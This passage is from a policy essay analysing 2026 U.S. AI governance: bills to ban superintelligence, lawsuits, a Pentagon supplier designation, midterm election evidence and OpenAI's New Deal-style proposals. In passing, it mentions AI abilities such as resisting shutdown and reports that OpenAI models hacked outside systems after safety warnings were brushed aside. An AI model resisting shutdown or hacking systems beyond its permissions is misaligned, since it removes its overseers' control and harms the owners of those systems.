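The signatories also cannot agree among themselves to stop training dangerous models without antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that tacit approval from federal officials was no defense for oil companies that had fixed prices. An agreement among rivals to hold back a product could face the same objection, so a coordinated pause probably needs a statute.

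The Accord at least passes one early test, because Trump published it and people can't consent to a rule they can't read. The government's own scheme for reviewing frontier models did not pass. In May, Trump cancelled a signing event for the order for this scheme because he thought the text might endanger America's lead over China, then signed a later version on June 2 without ceremony, as Fortune (2026) reported. In September, a coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked him to release the framework behind the order and objected to a confidential process.

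### The bills and proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, promised to "permanently ban" superintelligent AI, but no ordinary law can guarantee a permanent ban.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also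 have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

The bill's main weakness is its definition, which covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than far exceeding humans at nearly all intellectual work. Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI, and a prosecutor could plausibly read it that way. The broad definition also weakens the claim to a mandate. The AI Policy Institute found majority support for a ban over no regulation, but it asked about systems more powerful than today's, so the poll doesn't show that voters would outlaw the models they already use.

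The summary also leaves unclear whether the ban covers the government, which should worry anyone who fears the state's power more than a company's recklessness. It forbids any "person or entity" to build superintelligence, but courts normally presume that "person" in a statute doesn't include the government, and "entity" may not settle the matter. Congress should name the Pentagon explicitly if it wants the ban to apply there. The president could also dismiss the head of the new agency, and so would control the officials in charge of destroying a superintelligent system even if the president wanted to keep it.

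An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), takes a cruder but cleverer approach. It would stop new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The Senate sent it to committee on March 25. The moratorium would give AI companies, which have strong lobbyists, a reason to lobby for that law. But it would also stop data centres that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

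Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and Reason reported that he considers it a priority for the next Congress. This ban would also be hard to draft, because engineers already use AI to write the software that trains new models. A workable version might require a named person to approve each new training run and each change to the training method. Like other rules about who decides, it would stay useful longer than a threshold, but it would offer little protection if the person didn't understand the changes they were approving.

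Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation to slow development. He signed the Accord but told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu. In February he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, quotes that remark in support of a moratorium with no such condition. Antitrust law gives Amodei a respectable reason to want a statute instead of a private agreement. He also has an interest in such a law, since slowing everybody equally would help keep today's leading companies ahead.

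Pending bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could veto anything they pass, and overriding him would take many Republican votes.

### Two lawsuits

On November 12 the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, Claims Journal reported, and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

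The nonprofits' case is an odd test of Dickinson's view that general law can deal with new technology, because they are using the kind of old, general rule he favours to seek a more drastic result than any regulator has proposed. In 2004 California voters approved a measure that lets private parties sue under the state's main unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. The state's highest court has since accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to fight the practice it complains about, so the case may survive that stage. It would still be remarkable for a judge to order a stop to training under a consumer statute, and developers would challenge the order as a restraint on speech.

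The other case concerns the state's power over a company that tried to limit military use of its AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can cause a company to lose its defence business. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, and in mid-November the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described the ruling as still standing.

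The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That concern is understandable, because no army wants a supplier that could change how its systems behave in a war. But the same ability lets a company refuse to build tools of domestic repression, and a government that excludes such companies will end up buying from ones that don't object. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance, and voters haven't decided it either.

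### Whether the midterms turned on AI

The best evidence that AI mattered in the November 2026 elections comes from local ballots. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, tracked 47 local measures on data centres in ten states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with a median vote of about 77 percent. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters overturned four rezonings that their city council had approved, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Other counts differ slightly. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, gives 40 wins in 41 contests.

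These results are lopsided, but they come from a small and unusual group. Roughly 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, compared with about 112 million in the 2022 midterms. The voters on these measures lived in places where data centres were already a political issue. Someone could also vote to keep a data centre out of their town and still want the same models trained elsewhere.

National polls appear to contradict one another on how much AI matters to voters. Mills reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1 percent. In an October NBC poll, 3 percent named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. Yet data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in exit polls, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

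The low and high figures can both be true because they come from different questions. The low figures come from asking people to pick one issue, and PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten picked the economy and three in ten the state of democracy. The high figure comes from asking whether data centres mattered at all. Anyone claiming a mandate will quote the second kind of question, but the first is closer to what decides a vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) replies that hardly anybody would have named data centres in 2024, and that the issue feeds into anger about electricity prices. That is a fair point about data centres, but it makes the vote look even less like a judgement on superintelligence.

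The campaign evidence is mixed too. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. An exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had moved the same way, leaving less to disagree about. Even Greg Abbott, the defeated Texas governor, had grown more sceptical of data centres before election day.

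Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favouring AI. We would need to know how many Republican winners had similar records to judge whether those records hurt the losers. Republicans in Congress generally favoured data centres, and competitive seats in a bad year for the party would be enough to explain most of the losses. CBS News also found that most self-identified Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted predominantly Republican.

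In Newsweek's scorecard of lawmakers, the parties' average positions were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and party predicted a member's position only on data centres. Voters in 2026 therefore had a partisan choice about data centres, and only in some places. They had almost no partisan choice about whether companies may build superintelligence or what a president may do with it, so the elections couldn't settle either question.

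Leading the Future, a political network backed by investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, launched with about $100 million. But Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that pro-AI groups struggled to turn spending into victories. That is mildly reassuring for the test of fair opposition.

### How the measures compare

The comparison includes the local votes because they are the only measures on AI infrastructure that voters approved directly. The entries for the courts are predictions based on current doctrine, except where a court has already ruled.

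| Measure | Authority | Popular mandate | Judicial acceptance | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Political only, since the companies made promises and Congress passed nothing | Little, since nobody put it to voters, though polls favour oversight | Hardly relevant, since it gives courts almost nothing to enforce | Low, since signers can leave and the next president can drop it |
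| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None yet, though Congress could ban training under its commerce power | Partial, since most people want caution but prefer standards to a ban | Likely for a clear ban on training, doubtful for this definition | Moderate if enacted, since repeal takes a new law but the president controls the agency |
| Casar's ban on self-improvement | None yet, though it would regulate industrial conduct | Unproven, since no national contest turned on it | Likely if it covers what developers do and leaves publications alone | Moderate if enacted, since a rule about who decides ages slowly |
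| Amodei's proposal to slow development | None, since a company executive cannot make law | Partial, since 47 percent told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down, without endorsing any plan | Likely, since Congress may regulate the industry | Uncertain, since support may vanish if other countries speed up |
| Suit to halt frontier development | An existing state law, if judges read it very broadly | None for a halt, since the law's authors had no such use in mind | Doubtful, since an order this wide would be new | Low, since an appeal or a federal statute could end it |
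| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Existing federal law on suppliers | None for this use, since voters never considered it | Divided, since one court upheld it and another rejected its parallel | Low, since a new defence secretary could withdraw it |
| Local limits on data centres | Local power over land use, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1926 | Strong in each town, since large majorities answered a direct question | Likely, for the same reason as their authority | Moderate, since a state legislature can override a town |

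The measures in the table with the strongest mandates have the least reach. Stopping a data centre in Wilmington, for example, may not slow a frontier laboratory at all. The Accord reaches nearly every leading American developer but has almost no mandate or legal force. The Act would have both national reach and legal force, but its sponsors have not yet won a vote on it.

### Whether anyone has given a signal

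Ackerman's sequence begins with a signal from a leading institution, and the case that someone has given one is stronger than it first appears. Trump has personally made AI governance a presidential matter, with an accord, a task force and a comparison to a constitution. Voters have given the other party control of Congress, and several new governors ran against the industry's building plans. Vague goals don't disqualify a signal. Ackerman counts the 1932 election as a signal even though Roosevelt's platform promised to cut federal spending by a quarter.

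Roosevelt won the presidency and used it to demand new laws, but in 2026 the president is the main obstacle to them. Basu sums up the Accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser quoted by Mills, is wary of reading opposition to data centres as a national mandate, even for his own side. The people who want strict rules have a movement but no institution behind them. Sanders and Casar sponsor a bill, but its support was unclear in September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

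More basically, hardly anyone in this debate is asking for *constitutional* change. Supporters of licences and bans want statutes, which would mostly be enough for their aims. No candidate in 2026 built a campaign on the claim that the Constitution fails to protect citizens from a government that no longer needs their cooperation, or told voters that the Court's decision in *Slaughter* stood in the way of an independent AI regulator. No one has given a signal, so there is nothing yet to assess on the candour test, and I would put the present situation before the start of Ackerman's sequence.

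A signal could still come from Congress, which also led the fight for the Fourteenth Amendment. The new Democratic majorities could pass a bill requiring human control of powerful AI systems, Trump could veto it, and the parties could fight the 2028 election over the veto. Voters would then have a specific text and a real disagreement to decide. If both parties instead agree on a modest safety law, the country may be better governed, but there will be no constitutional moment.

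### OpenAI's New Deal

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* in April 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that superintelligence would require a new social contract on the scale of the Progressive Era and the New Deal. The paper proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth from AI. It also proposes shifting taxes from wages towards capital, supporting trials of a 32-hour week without a pay cut, and expanding benefits automatically when AI displaces workers.

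The proposals do resemble the New Deal. They respond to economic change that individuals can't insure themselves against, and they try to spread the gains widely. The proposed taxes also address a weakness in Roosevelt's design, because Social Security depends on wage taxes, which would raise less money if machines did more of the work. Business leaders took part in the New Deal too. Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, published a plan in 1931 for trade associations to regulate their own industries under federal supervision, and the National Industrial Recovery Act did something similar two years later.

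But that Act failed. The parts of the New Deal that survived were mostly those business had fought, including the right to bargain collectively, and Roosevelt ran in 1936 against what he called "economic royalists". Voters could judge his programme partly by who opposed it. OpenAI is proposing the terms on which the public should accept a technology it sells. That doesn't make its ideas bad, but it does make the company a poor judge of whether they are enough. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

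Most of the programme in OpenAI's paper would not need constitutional change either. Congress can tax income from capital, pay benefits and run a fund under powers that the Supreme Court has accepted since 1937, although a tax on wealth itself would be legally doubtful. The paper also focuses more on sharing the gains from superintelligence than on whether anyone should be allowed to build it.

The wealth fund could build public opposition to limits on AI training, which its supporters should consider before adopting it. Citizens who received an annual payment from AI profits would defend it as workers defended Social Security, and a limit on training would look to them like a cut in their income. A fund that paid out from general taxes, or that kept paying during a pause, would give people a stake in the programme but not in the speed of AI development.
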